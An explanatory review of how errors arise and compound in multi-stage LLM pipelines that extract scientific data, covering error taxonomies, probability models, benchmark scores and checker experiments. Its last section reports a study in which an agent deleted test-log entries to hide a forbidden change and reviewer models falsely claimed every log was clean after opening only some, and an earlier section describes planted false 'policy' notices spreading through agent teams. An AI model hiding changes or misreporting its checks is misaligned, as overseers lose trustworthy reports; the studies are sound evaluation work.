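# Reliability of multi-stage LLM agent pipelines that extract and merge data

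## What is an extraction pipeline, and where can a record go wrong?

An extraction pipeline is a sequence of programs that turns written documents into rows of a database. Each program, or stage, works on the output of the one before it. In most pipelines built since about 2023, the stage that reads the documents is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It receives the text of a paper and returns the numbers and facts in a fixed format. Scientists build these pipelines because most measurements exist only in print. According to the review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026), the materials literature alone contains about ten million publications, and only a small fraction of their contents has reached a structured database.

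Copying data from papers by hand works, but it doesn't keep up with new research. Researchers once copied about 100 parameters for 42,400 perovskite solar cells, a rapidly developing type of thin-film cell, from some 15,000 papers, but their database stops at 2021. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated successor, whose architecture is the worked example below.

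Many recent pipelines divide the work among several agents. An agent is a model with its own instructions and tools. The harness is the software that runs those tools and determines what text the model receives. A reader agent extracts structured values from a source, and an aggregator, which can be another model or ordinary code, merges the values from all the readers into one dataset. A hand-off is the point at which one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Hand-offs matter for reliability because a later stage often receives only the previous stage's output, without the source.

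### Three papers, one electrolyte

An invented example makes the vocabulary concrete. Three papers report the ionic conductivity of the same gel electrolyte, the material that carries ions between a battery's electrodes. Paper A prints 1.2 mS/cm, paper B prints 0.0011 S/cm and paper C prints 0.13 S/m. One S/cm equals 1,000 mS/cm and one S/m equals 10 mS/cm, so the correct records look like this:

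| Value and unit as printed | Value in mS/cm | Material | Temperature | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mS/cm | 1.2 | Gel electrolyte G | 25 °C | Paper A, page 4, Table 2, row 3: "1.2" |
| 0.0011 S/cm | 1.1 | Gel electrolyte G | 25 °C | Paper B, page 6, running text: "0.0011 S/cm" |
| 0.13 S/m | 1.3 | Gel electrolyte G | 25 °C | Paper C, page 3, Table 1, row 1: "0.13" |

The true mean is 1.2 mS/cm. Each row is a record, and each entry in it is a field. The schema is the agreed list of fields, with their names, types, allowed values and meanings. Provenance is the stored link from a value back to its place in the source. The merge key is the set of fields used to decide whether two records describe the same thing; here it is material plus temperature. If the key were material alone, the average would wrongly include a measurement at 60 °C.

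Real records need more fields than this. Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, collects Pockels coefficients, which state how strongly an electric field changes a crystal's refractive index, and writes each record as

ρ = (m, ℓ, v, u, c, π, s),

where m is the material, ℓ the label of the coefficient, v the value, u the unit, c the measurement conditions, π the kind of origin (measured, computed, derived) and s the source paper and page. The conditions c alone include temperature, strain, wavelength, frequency, substrate and whether the sample was a film or a bulk crystal. A mistake in any one of these can make the whole record wrong while the number stays right.

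### From the paper to the database

An extraction pipeline starts by finding documents. *LitCurate* (Shakya, Samuels and colleagues, 2026) split this step between models and code to build a database of how minerals of the Earth's lower mantle compress under pressure. A model turned the research goal into 20 search queries. Code sent them to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, then removed duplicates from 12,000 results and ranked 1,846 candidates. A model cut these to 1,030 by reading abstracts. The papers were then downloaded, converted to text, filtered by keyword in code and screened again by a model on the full text, which left 312 for extraction.

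Conversion comes next, and is needed because a PDF records where characters sit on a page, not what they mean. Specialised software usually reconstructs the reading order and rebuilds the tables. Sundaram and colleagues warn that people underestimate this step, since a truncated article or garbled formula damages every record that depends on it. *Beyond String Matching* (2026) tested parsers on 451 tables from 100 synthetic pages. Even the best performers, Google's Gemini 3 models, altered values and attached cells to the wrong headers, and other parsers often left out whole tables.

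Some pipelines have no separate converter. Black (2026), in *A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature*, submits PDFs directly to a model that handles text, tables and figures together. This design is simpler, but the files may still be converted out of the user's view. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes uploading 536 papers as PDFs to OpenAI's models. OpenAI parses the files internally, so when a field came back wrong, the researchers could not tell whether the parser or the model had caused the error.

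A model nearly always does the reading. The harness supplies the paper's text, the instructions and the schema, and the model returns its answer as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. Code then checks the answer against the schema. In the disease-model study, the answers for all 536 papers eventually passed that check, but some fields were still wrong. A wrong or missing value that passes the format checks and raises no error message is called a silent error.

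The next step is to convert units and names to a common form. Code usually does the arithmetic. Shakya and colleagues left this step out of their pipeline because the rules differ between disciplines, and handled it after export. They found 33 different spellings of units for a single quantity, the volume of a mineral at zero pressure, and mapped them onto four.

LitCurate merges records with code, whereas *Material Database Agent* (Chandrasekhar, Barati Farimani and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent. Its parallel reader agents each write a JSON file per paper, and another agent reads all the files and writes the final table. A bug in a merging program can drop or duplicate records, but the program repeats the same error on the same input. A model that writes out hundreds of rows can also miscopy a digit in any of them. Duplicates need judgement in either design, and Black's pipeline shows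 suspected duplicates to a person, who keeps or discards them.

Code can count easily, so there is little reason to let a model count from memory at this stage. In *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents wrote literature reviews, a related task that involves screening and counting papers but no merging of measurements. The agents communicated only through files, and a conducting agent had to confirm that each file existed and was well formed before it started the next step. In one run, the number of accepted papers was 114 in an agent's summary, 117 in its table of topics and 125 in its log of decisions, while the dataset held 123. In the other run, the conducting agent recomputed the counts from the log at every step, and no count differed between the files of the screening stage.

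A gate is a check at a hand-off that accepts, holds or rejects a value. Datta's gate accepts a record only if the value is physically possible for that crystal, the record reports the paper's own result with enough context to interpret it, and its symbol maps to a known label. The gate sends any other record to a review list or rejects it, and stores the reason. The last step, publishing, is again done by code, which uploads the surviving records with links to their sources.

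### The perovskite database as an architecture

Shabih and colleagues use a model to read papers and code for the surrounding steps. A watcher program follows the news feeds of scientific journals and uses text patterns to find candidate papers. It matches loosely on the feed summaries, because they are often cut short, and then strictly on the full abstracts. It also drops reviews and simulation studies. Over 106 days it screened 91,387 papers and found 311 relevant ones, of which 75 were open access and went on to extraction.

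Code extracts the text from each PDF, and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, fills in a fixed schema with each solar cell's efficiency, current, voltage, layers, processing steps and stability. The interface constrains the model to valid field names and types. If the answer still does not fit the schema, the harness sends it back to the model with the error message, up to three times.

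Two checks in code follow the unit conversion. The first searches the PDF for every extracted number, allowing for rounding and for changes of scale, so that 0.548 volts counts as present if the text has 548 (millivolts). It deletes any number it can't find. The second uses the definition of a solar cell's efficiency. Under standard illumination,

efficiency (%) = current density (mA/cm²) × voltage (V) × fill factor (%) / 100,

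where the fill factor describes how close the cell comes to delivering its maximum voltage and current at once. A cell with 25 mA/cm², 1.10 V and 80% must therefore have an efficiency of 22.0%. Suppose the model takes the voltage from a neighbouring cell in the same table, 1.15 V. The number search finds 1.15 in the PDF and lets it pass, but the formula now gives 23.0%, and the program discards any cell that misses its reported efficiency by more than 0.2 percentage points. The formula covers only four quantities, however. A processing temperature from the wrong cell would pass both checks.

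The remaining records go automatically to NOMAD, an open repository for materials data, each with a link to its paper. This automatic process has added 7,816 devices from 2,582 publications. Its precision was above 0.9 in the team's own test.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score a pipeline, researchers compare its output with a gold standard, a reference dataset that people made by hand. Suppose the gold standard lists ten conductivity values, and the pipeline gets six right, gets two wrong and leaves two empty. Precision is the share of extracted values that are right, here 6 of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true values that the pipeline found, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. Sundaram and colleagues consider low precision worse than low recall, because a wrong entry goes unnoticed until somebody checks it independently.

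The trouble is that teams count a wrong value differently. Shabih and colleagues treat a field as found if it contains anything at all, so a wrong value lowers precision and leaves recall untouched. Shakya and colleagues do nearly the reverse. They count a false positive only where the gold standard has no value, and book a wrong number as a miss, which lowers recall. Applied to the same ten values, the rules give:

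| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value counts against both | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Shabih and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Shakya and colleagues, on matched records | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A published precision or recall figure means little without the rule used to score it, and when pipelines are ranked by F1 across papers, the ranking may reflect differences in scoring rules rather than in the pipelines.

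### Five places where an error can start

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory that built the Pockels database, provides the most useful classification of errors. It sorts them by where they arise and illustrates most of them with cases from the laboratory's own pipeline.

| Origin | What goes wrong | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The paper is wrong, or it quotes someone else's value | A paper on another material quoted a gallium arsenide coefficient for comparison, and the value entered as a new measurement |
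| Conversion to text | Software damages characters, formulas or tables | A clean-up step broke the formula BaTiO₃ into "Ba Ti O", and every later stage worked on the damaged text |
| Extraction | A number gets the wrong label, unit or material | The crystal direction ⟨110⟩ became a coefficient of 110 pm/V |
| Context | The number is right, but its condition is wrong or gone | "5 kV/cm", a field strength, became a temperature of 5 K |
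| Harmonisation | Conversion to common units or notation changes the meaning | The program changed the unit label and left the number as it was |

All five errors can happen to the conductivity records. Paper C may contain a misprint. A converter may drop the decimal point in 1.2 and pass on 12, or it may insert a decimal point that isn't there. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists the case of software reading a speck or line break as a decimal point inside a whole number. A reader agent may pick up the value of the electrolyte one row below. It may also lose the 25 °C. The harmonising step may relabel paper B's 0.0011 as mS/cm without multiplying by 1,000. Harmonisation problems also include unit drift, where the unit or scale behind a field changes but the numbers still merge as if it were constant, and schema drift, where a field's name, type or meaning changes unnoticed.

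Invented numbers, the error people most associate with language models, are nearly absent from this list. Manoj and colleagues confirmed none in their campaign. Their gate held three values, but only because the number did not appear word for word in the stored snippet. Most of their documented errors began with something that was on the page, though one campaign with one main model can't show how common invented numbers are elsewhere.

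### Errors that other papers can outvote, and errors that repeat

An engineer can use an error's origin to decide where to make repairs. Whether comparing papers can reveal the error depends on whether it is random or systematic. A random error occurs in one paper independently of what happens in the others. If the converter loses the decimal point in paper A, for example, the three values become 12, 1.1 and 1.3 mS/cm. Their mean jumps to 4.8, but the median (the middle value) is 1.3, which is close to the truth, and the 12 stands out.

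A systematic error repeats across records. In the example, if paper B also used S/m and printed 0.11, a pipeline that always misread S/m as S/cm would produce values of 1.2, 110 and 130 mS/cm. The median would be 110, and the one correct record would look like the mistake. Manoj and colleagues point out that no purely statistical test can help once most of the values are wrong. Catching the error then requires a physical law that the values violate, or provenance that leads back to the printed unit.

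Many of these errors have a recognizable size. A wrong unit prefix or a lost decimal point multiplies the value by a constant, which shifts it by a fixed distance on a logarithmic scale. Researchers measure this distance in dex, the difference in base-10 logarithm, so 1 dex is a factor of ten. The lost decimal point shifted paper A's value by 1 dex, and the misread unit shifted the others by 2 dex. Certain tensor notations differ by a factor of two, or about 0.3 dex. There is no reason to expect genuine disagreement between laboratories to fall at these particular distances.

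Outvoting also assumes that the votes are independent, and in the literature many are not. Of the 1,334 entries that Shakya and colleagues extracted, 742 were values quoted from earlier work and 588 were new determinations. If a popular reference contains a misprint, every paper that quotes it adds another vote for the wrong number. Shakya and colleagues label the two kinds of entry, so a user can exclude the quoted values.

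The pipeline can also make errors in different records dependent on each other. One model with one prompt may misread the same notation in the same way in every paper that uses it, and comparing the resulting records would not expose the mistake because they would agree. Shabih and colleagues count it as an advantage that one model applies the same logic to every paper. They have a point, since 13 experts who annotated perovskite papers by hand all agreed in only 13% of cases. But people who disagree at least make different mistakes, which a comparison can expose.

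## How fast do errors add up across fields, stages and tables?

A chain of good stages can still produce poor data, because a value has to come through all of them intact. The simplest estimate multiplies probabilities. Suppose a pipeline has n stages, each handles a value correctly with probability p, and a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The final value is then correct with probability

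P(correct) = pⁿ.

If four stages (text conversion, extraction, unit conversion and merging) are each right 95% of the time, the pipeline gets 0.95⁴, or 81%, of values right, and almost one in five is wrong.

The same formula applies to the fields of a record. If each of ten fields is right 98% of the time, all ten are right in about 82% of records (0.98¹⁰). A table of fifty such records has 500 fields, and the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 24,000.

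| Accuracy per field | Ten-field record fully correct | Fifty such records all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | practically never |
| 98% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 61% |

Few analyses need a flawless table. At 98% accuracy per field, about nine of the fifty records contain an error, but these errors may barely change an average over all fifty. A search for the highest conductivity is more sensitive to errors, since one misplaced decimal point can change the result.

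### What a checker adds

Now add a checker after every stage that corrects a share d of the errors. A stage then fails only if it makes a mistake and the checker misses it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), so

P(correct) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]ⁿ.

With p = 95% and d = 80%, each stage fails 1% of the time, so the probability that all four stages succeed is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. Without the checker it is 81%, so even a checker that misses a fifth of errors improves reliability a lot.

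The formula doesn't account for a checker changing correct values to wrong ones. If the checker does this to 2% of correct values, each stage succeeds 97.1% of the time and the four-stage figure drops to 89%. Even a low rate of false corrections adds many errors because correct values far outnumber wrong ones.

The result also depends on whether the checker corrects an error or only deletes the value, as the efficiency formula in the perovskite pipeline does. Of 100 values that go through the four unchecked stages, about 81 come out right and 19 wrong. If a final checker deletes 80% of the wrong ones, 81 right and about 4 wrong values remain. Precision rises to about 96%, but recall stays at 81%.

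### Errors with a common cause

The product formula assumes that errors are independent, but many extraction errors aren't. Suppose a converter ruins every field in one paper out of fifty and handles the rest perfectly. Each field is still right 98% of the time, but a ten-field record is also right 98% of the time, instead of the 82% the formula gives. A table of fifty records, five from each of ten papers, has no errors 82% of the time instead of almost never. When a paper fails, all five of its records are wrong.

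Field accuracy therefore only sets limits on record accuracy. If each of ten fields is wrong 2% of the time, between 2% and 20% of records contain an error. The share is 2% if the errors all fall in the same records and 20% if no record has more than one. If errors are independent, it is about 18%, close to the worst case. The simple formula, which assumes independence, therefore usually overestimates how many records contain an error.

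Misreading a convention, such as taking S/m for S/cm, causes clusters of errors across papers but doesn't affect tables without that unit. The average accuracy over many tables may look respectable even when some tables are perfect and others are useless.

### Errors that disappear, and records that never appear

The formula also assumes that an error is permanent. Sometimes a later stage repairs it, for instance when a merging agent sees a conductivity of 110 mS/cm beside two values near 1.2 and goes back to the paper. Let r be the chance that a stage repairs an error it receives, and c the share of correct values. Each stage changes c according to

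c(next) = p·c + r·(1 − c).

If each stage keeps a correct value correct with probability p = 95% and repairs a wrong one with probability r = 30%, 88% of values are correct after four stages. As more stages are added, the share levels off at r / (1 − p + r), here 86%. This is the optimistic case, because a later stage can repair a value only if it still has access to the source and something prompts it to check.

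Missing records are harder to detect than wrong values, which may violate a physical law or disagree with neighbouring values. If the search step misses a paper, the reader agent never receives it, and careful extraction or merging can't recover its measurements. Unless a later stage searches again, recall at every later stage can't exceed recall at the first.

Current agents miss many relevant documents at the search stage. *MExAS* (2026) tests whether agents can find every relevant document in a collection, using ten search tasks with ten random half-collections each. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached an average F1 of 64.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had a recall of 62.8%. When the agents didn't have to search and only judged whether documents were relevant, F1 rose to between 92.9% and 94.0%. So the agents could recognise a relevant document but often didn't find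 it. A literature pipeline that began with a recall of 62.8% would miss more than a third of the relevant papers even if every later stage were perfect.

### Cells, rows and whole tables in WideSearch

The most useful measurements of how small errors become large ones come from *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark outside the scientific literature. It gives agents 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and each requires a table compiled from the web. One question asks for every concert Taylor Swift gave between January 2010 and May 2025, with date, tour name, country, city and venue. Its reference table has 533 rows and 2,665 cells. All but two of the 200 tables have at least 100 cells.

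A program matches the agent's rows to the reference rows by a key, such as the date, and scores the table at three levels. Cell-level F1 scores each cell separately. Row-level F1 counts a row as correct only if all its cells are right. Whole-table success requires every cell to be right, with no row missing and none added. The relation between the three levels carries over, at least roughly, to a pipeline that reads a known set of papers, but the absolute scores don't, because these agents have to discover the rows for themselves.

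In 2025, Wong and colleagues found that scores fell sharply from cells to rows to whole tables. A team of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 got a cell F1 of 62.2%, a row F1 of 38.5% and 3.6% of tables completely right. A team running on OpenAI's o3 did best on whole tables, with 5.1%. The later conference version, *WideSearch* (Wong et al., 2026), reports 7% for the best system. Ten volunteers, who each worked alone on two questions with any tools and as much time as they wanted, got 20% of their tables completely right. Several people who check each other's work can get close to 100%.

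Newer systems have improved most on cells. In *WebSwarm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents repeatedly split a search into smaller ones as results came in, and scored all three levels on the English half. In *SearchOS-V1*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared map of which cells were filled, missing or in dispute, so that the next free agent could work on a gap. They reported about 80% for cells and 57% for rows, but no whole-table figure. The highest whole-table rates come from OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a comparison of search engines by a company that gives developers access to many models. In its August 2026 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 21 of 100 tables from search excerpts, without opening full pages.

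| System | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (Wong and colleagues) | 57.9% | 31.7% | 2.3% |
| Team, Claude Sonnet 4 (Wong and colleagues) | 62.2% | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| Team, o3 (Wong and colleagues) | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| Team, GLM-4.5, English half (Song and colleagues) | 74.4% | 44.1% | 7.0% |
| Team, GLM-5, best of three runs (Zhang and colleagues) | 80.3% | 56.5% | not reported |
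| GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 tables (OpenRouter) | 84.0% | not reported | 21.0% |
| One person, 20 tables (Wong and colleagues) | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20.0% |

The table overstates the improvement since 2025 because Zhang and colleagues ran each question three times and kept the best score. A user couldn't pick the best run without the reference table. Keeping the best of four runs raises the scores of the 2025 team on Claude Sonnet 4 from 62.2% to 73.1% for cells and from 38.5% to 52.2% for rows. On roughly equal terms, the row score has therefore risen by about 4 points since 2025, rather than the 18 shown in the table. OpenRouter also warns that the questions are public, so newer models may have seen some answers in training.

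The software around the model accounts for part of the progress. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna throughout and changed only the interface it used to access the web. Cell F1 ranged from 66.0% with a command-line browser to 78.2% with their own interface, which stores each item on a page with the context needed to interpret it, such as a price with its product name.

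### How strongly do the errors cluster?

The whole-table figures can't come from independent errors. If each cell were right 84% of the time independently of the others, a table of 100 cells would be flawless about 3 times in 100 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's tables were flawless 21 times in 100, and most of them are larger than that. Tables with hundreds of cells therefore fail about as often as tables with nine independent cells would. The 84% is an F1 score, which isn't exactly the probability that a cell is right, but no reasonable adjustment for that would close a gap this large.

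Rows show a milder version of the same pattern. If errors were independent, a cell score of 80.3% would make a five-cell row right about 33% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues measured 56.5%. Part of the gap comes from missing rows, which lose all their cells at once. But a gap remains in precision, which counts only what the agents wrote down. There, the cell score of 83.9% would predict 42% for five-cell rows, and the measured figure was 59.0%.

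Much of the clustering probably comes from differences in how hard the questions are. Agents get easy tables, with all the facts on one well-kept page, entirely right and make most of their errors on hard ones. In OpenRouter's runs, for example, Claude Opus 5 scored only 68.2% for cells, nearly 16 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, but completed 20.2% of tables, almost as many as Sol. An average over cells can't distinguish a system that makes a few mistakes everywhere from one that does some tables perfectly and others badly. These results show that errors cluster, but not how much of the clustering is due to question difficulty and how much to shared technical causes such as a bad conversion.

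Omissions are the larger problem in both years. Wong and colleagues found recall well below precision in every part of their test. Agents skipped some of the searches a question required, or gave up after one search failed. Zhang and colleagues' system beat the strongest earlier system by 5.5 points on cell recall but only 0.1 points on cell precision, as one would expect from a design that sends agents to fill empty cells.

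Repeated attempts often fail to produce a flawless table, even when the model can get most of the individual facts right. Wong and colleagues let Kimi K2 try each question up to 128 times and kept its best attempt. Cell F1 rose to nearly 80%, but the model produced at least one flawless table for fewer than 20% of the questions.

Cell, row and table scores all fall on harder questions. On WideSeekBench, the test set of *WideSeek*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a cell F1 of 21.0%, a row F1 of 4.5% and no complete tables.

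### How one error spreads through a team

In the calculations so far, an error stays in the value where it began. Agents that read each other's output can also take over a false statement and build on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the way epidemiologists model an infection. An agent has adopted an error if its output states the false claim or depends on it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. In the next round it is

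sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over all agents j whose output agent i reads. β is the probability that an agent adopts the error from one such output, and δ is the probability that an agent drops it again. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the agents upstream passes the error on.

While few agents hold the error, their number changes each round by a factor of about 1 − δ + β·ρ(A). The matrix A records who reads whom, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) equals k. The error spreads when the factor exceeds 1, that is, when

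β·ρ(A) > δ.

Suppose β is 10% and δ is 30%. In a team of five where everyone reads everyone else, ρ(A) is 4 and the factor is 1.1, so the error spreads. If each agent reads only two others, the factor is 0.9 and the error dies out.

The growth condition never holds in a strictly one-way extraction pipeline, because no output returns to an earlier stage and ρ(A) is therefore zero. An error can still travel down the line, however. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 for chains of agents. If each hand-off happens once, the product formula gives a probability of 0.92³, or 78%, that an error passes through three of them. The growth condition matters for teams that discuss and revise, because an error can spread again in every round.

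Xie and colleagues measured the spread in six popular frameworks for building agent teams by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the error once they had it.

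In two frameworks where a central agent directs the rest, an error planted in the central agent reached 100% of the team, while an error planted in a worker reached 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An extraction pipeline with many readers and one aggregator has a similar structure. A reader's mistake usually affects the records from one paper, but a wrong conversion rule in the aggregator can affect the records from every paper.

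Xie and colleagues also argue that an error does more damage when it is corrected late. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated output, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. But this measure counts output produced before the correction, so it is bound to grow with delay. It doesn't measure whether a late correction is less likely to work.

### What planted errors cannot show

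The errors in the experiment were planted, so it measures how often errors survive but not how often they arise. A database's error rate depends on both. If 2% of values start out wrong and 90% of those errors survive, 1.8% of the final values are wrong. If 0.1% start out wrong, the same survival rate leaves 0.09% wrong.

Whether a planted error survives depends heavily on how it is presented. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages, not as instructions. Plainly worded claims rarely reached the final product, with rates near zero in most settings and 46.7% in the worst. When the claims were presented as company policy or as an urgent security fix, the rate rose to between 76.7% and 100% in five of the six frameworks. A misread number in a JSON file has no such authority behind it, but an aggregator copies values whether or not they seem authoritative.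 Which effect is stronger in an extraction pipeline is an open question, since the experiments used data analysis, mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions.

The model treats β and δ as constant, although a strange value should be easier to reject than a plausible one. It also follows a single known claim, while a real extraction run contains many unknown errors, some of which cancel out or make others easier to detect. Its close fit to the measured curves is weak evidence for it, because a model with two adjustable parameters can match many curves that rise and then level off. Xie and colleagues describe the growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

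## Do later agents catch the mistakes of earlier ones?

Errors become harder to spot once a number has gone through a calculation or a rewrite. Singh and Pawar (2026) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. Although the chain produces a report rather than a database, its errors are wrong numbers, and every agent after the first works without the source documents, as in many extraction pipelines.

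The first agent, the Researcher, extracts figures from company filings. An Analyst computes changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. All four ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and worked through 140 questions with known answers. Each time the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three of its numbers, 346 in total. The program moved dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

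### From a wrong cost to an approved report

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing. The Researcher gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst compares the wrong figure with the previous year's and gets an increase of 8.3%. If that percentage is taken at face value, the previous year's figure was about $65.7 billion, so the cost actually fell by about 4%. The Writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruptions. The Reviewer sees only the prose, finds no contradiction in it and approves the report. A checker could have caught the original error by looking up one figure in the filing, but catching the wrong growth rate requires looking up two figures and redoing the calculation.

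Two checkers examined the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, a more capable model, which had to flag suspicious claims without a source to check them against. The other was a program that compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | GPT-4o flags the error | Program flags the error | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
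| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the first hand-off, where figures became calculations, and hardly changed at the last, where the Reviewer only edited.

Part of the fall in detection rates is more harmless, however, because agents sometimes leave the wrong number out, and a checker can't flag a number that is no longer in the text. In a second version of the chain, also without checks, the wrong number was still present in 92.2% of cases after the Analyst but in only 65.9% after the Writer. The fall therefore reflects both errors that became harder to recognise and errors that disappeared, although a growth rate computed from a missing number may remain in the text.

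Even at the first stage, a model without the source can only judge whether a value is plausible. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's altered output to several models, whose detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, because a large company's costs could easily be 20% higher. Likewise, a conductivity of 1.5 mS/cm for the gel electrolyte looks as reasonable as the true 1.2.

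### Checks at every hand-off

Singh and Pawar then rebuilt the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and compared three arrangements. The first had no check, the second ran a number-matching program on the final report, and the third ran the same program as a gate at each of the three hand-offs. When a gate found a wrong number, it attached a note with the correct number and an instruction for the next agent to use it.

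| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survive | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Cases counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than its method. But the check at the end could only flag errors, not correct them, so about as many errors were bound to survive as with no check. A fair comparison would have let the final check make corrections too.

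The gates also had a list of correct values, which no extraction pipeline has. A gate on newly extracted data has to test something else, such as whether the number appears in the paper.

The correct value didn't always reach the report, even when the gates had it. The gates flagged 266 errors, only one of which was a false alarm, but in 87 cases the downstream agents removed the wrong number without adding the correct one. The 54.0% correction rate also overstates the gates' effect, since the rate was 26.6% with no check, presumably because some correct figures also appeared elsewhere in the text.

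Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for most of the drop in the quality score. But the score is noisy. Reports with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no check, even though an end check can't change the report. Reports with gates scored 0.23 points lower than reports with no check, which is a smaller difference. The scoring model also rated only a report's consistency, so a fluent report about a false number could get full marks.

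### Why three gates caught little more than one

For each gate, Singh and Pawar define an escape rate s, the share of errors that it misses, and multiply the rates to predict how many errors survive:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

The measured figure was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to numbers that the program failed to match after a change of format, such as "$71.2 billion" and "71.2B". A more basic problem is that the formula treats the gates as independent. Independent gates with these escape rates would together catch about 89% of errors. The three gates caught 76.9%, and the first alone caught 75.4%. The second gate flagged about 179 errors, but the second and third together caught only about five that the first had missed. This overlap is to be expected because all three gates run the same program against the same reference values, so if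 the program can't match a number at the first gate, it will probably fail to match it at the next two.

The formula also ignores errors that disappear without being caught. All three gates missed 23.1% of the errors, but only 16.2% were in the final reports, so some of the missed numbers must have dropped out along the way. Ignoring these disappearances makes the prediction too high, while assuming independence makes it too low. The two mistakes partly cancel, so the model describes the pipeline less well than the gap between its prediction and the measurement suggests.

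Judging by its confidence interval, the 89.3% escape rate at the third gate is a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer present when the gate ran. The wrong number was still present in only 24.6% of cases by then. The gate flagged the other 10.7%, which could be as much as 43% of the errors that remained. The escape rate therefore may not support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that an error is almost irrecoverable once it is part of a narrative.

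The first hand-off is still the best place for a gate, because the raw number is available there for comparison. A second gate is worth adding mainly if it tests something different. It is unknown how many errors such gates would stop in a literature pipeline. The planted errors were large and artificial, the models were old, and Singh and Pawar didn't test agents that pass on structured fields with links to the source, as a good extraction pipeline does.

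### Can a model review a finished table?

Many pipelines use a model as the second reader. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A researcher had extracted data by hand from ten documents on health goals in urban planning into a table. The model was given the table and the documents, five at a time, and had to compare each row with its source. When the table was correct, the model proposed 38 additional passages, of which eight were potentially useful and four didn't come from the document under review.

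The team then inserted errors into the table and repeated the review.

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy goal | 0 of 7 |
| Entries swapped between columns | 0 of 8 |
| Entries swapped between documents | 0 of 10 |
| Unrelated sentence | 1 of 4 |
| All | 2 of 39 |

The model confirmed the swapped entries and cited page numbers in support. A page reference from a model is therefore evidence of a check only if a person or a program opens the page and finds the value there.

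The failure on dates is odd because the same model had correctly extracted the publication date from all ten documents when it had to fill in the field itself. During extraction, however, it worked on one document at a time and wasn't shown an existing answer. Either difference could explain the result, and a single trial with ten documents can't separate their effects.

Tests of current models suggest that the amount of work is one reason later agents miss mistakes. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) asked models to review the test logs of their teammates, one of which had deleted entries to hide a forbidden change. A model gave a false all-clear if it opened only some of the logs, didn't report the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave no false all-clears with one or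 four teammates, but did so in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. With sixteen teammates, Gemini 4 Argon gave a false all-clear in 6% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all the logs every time.

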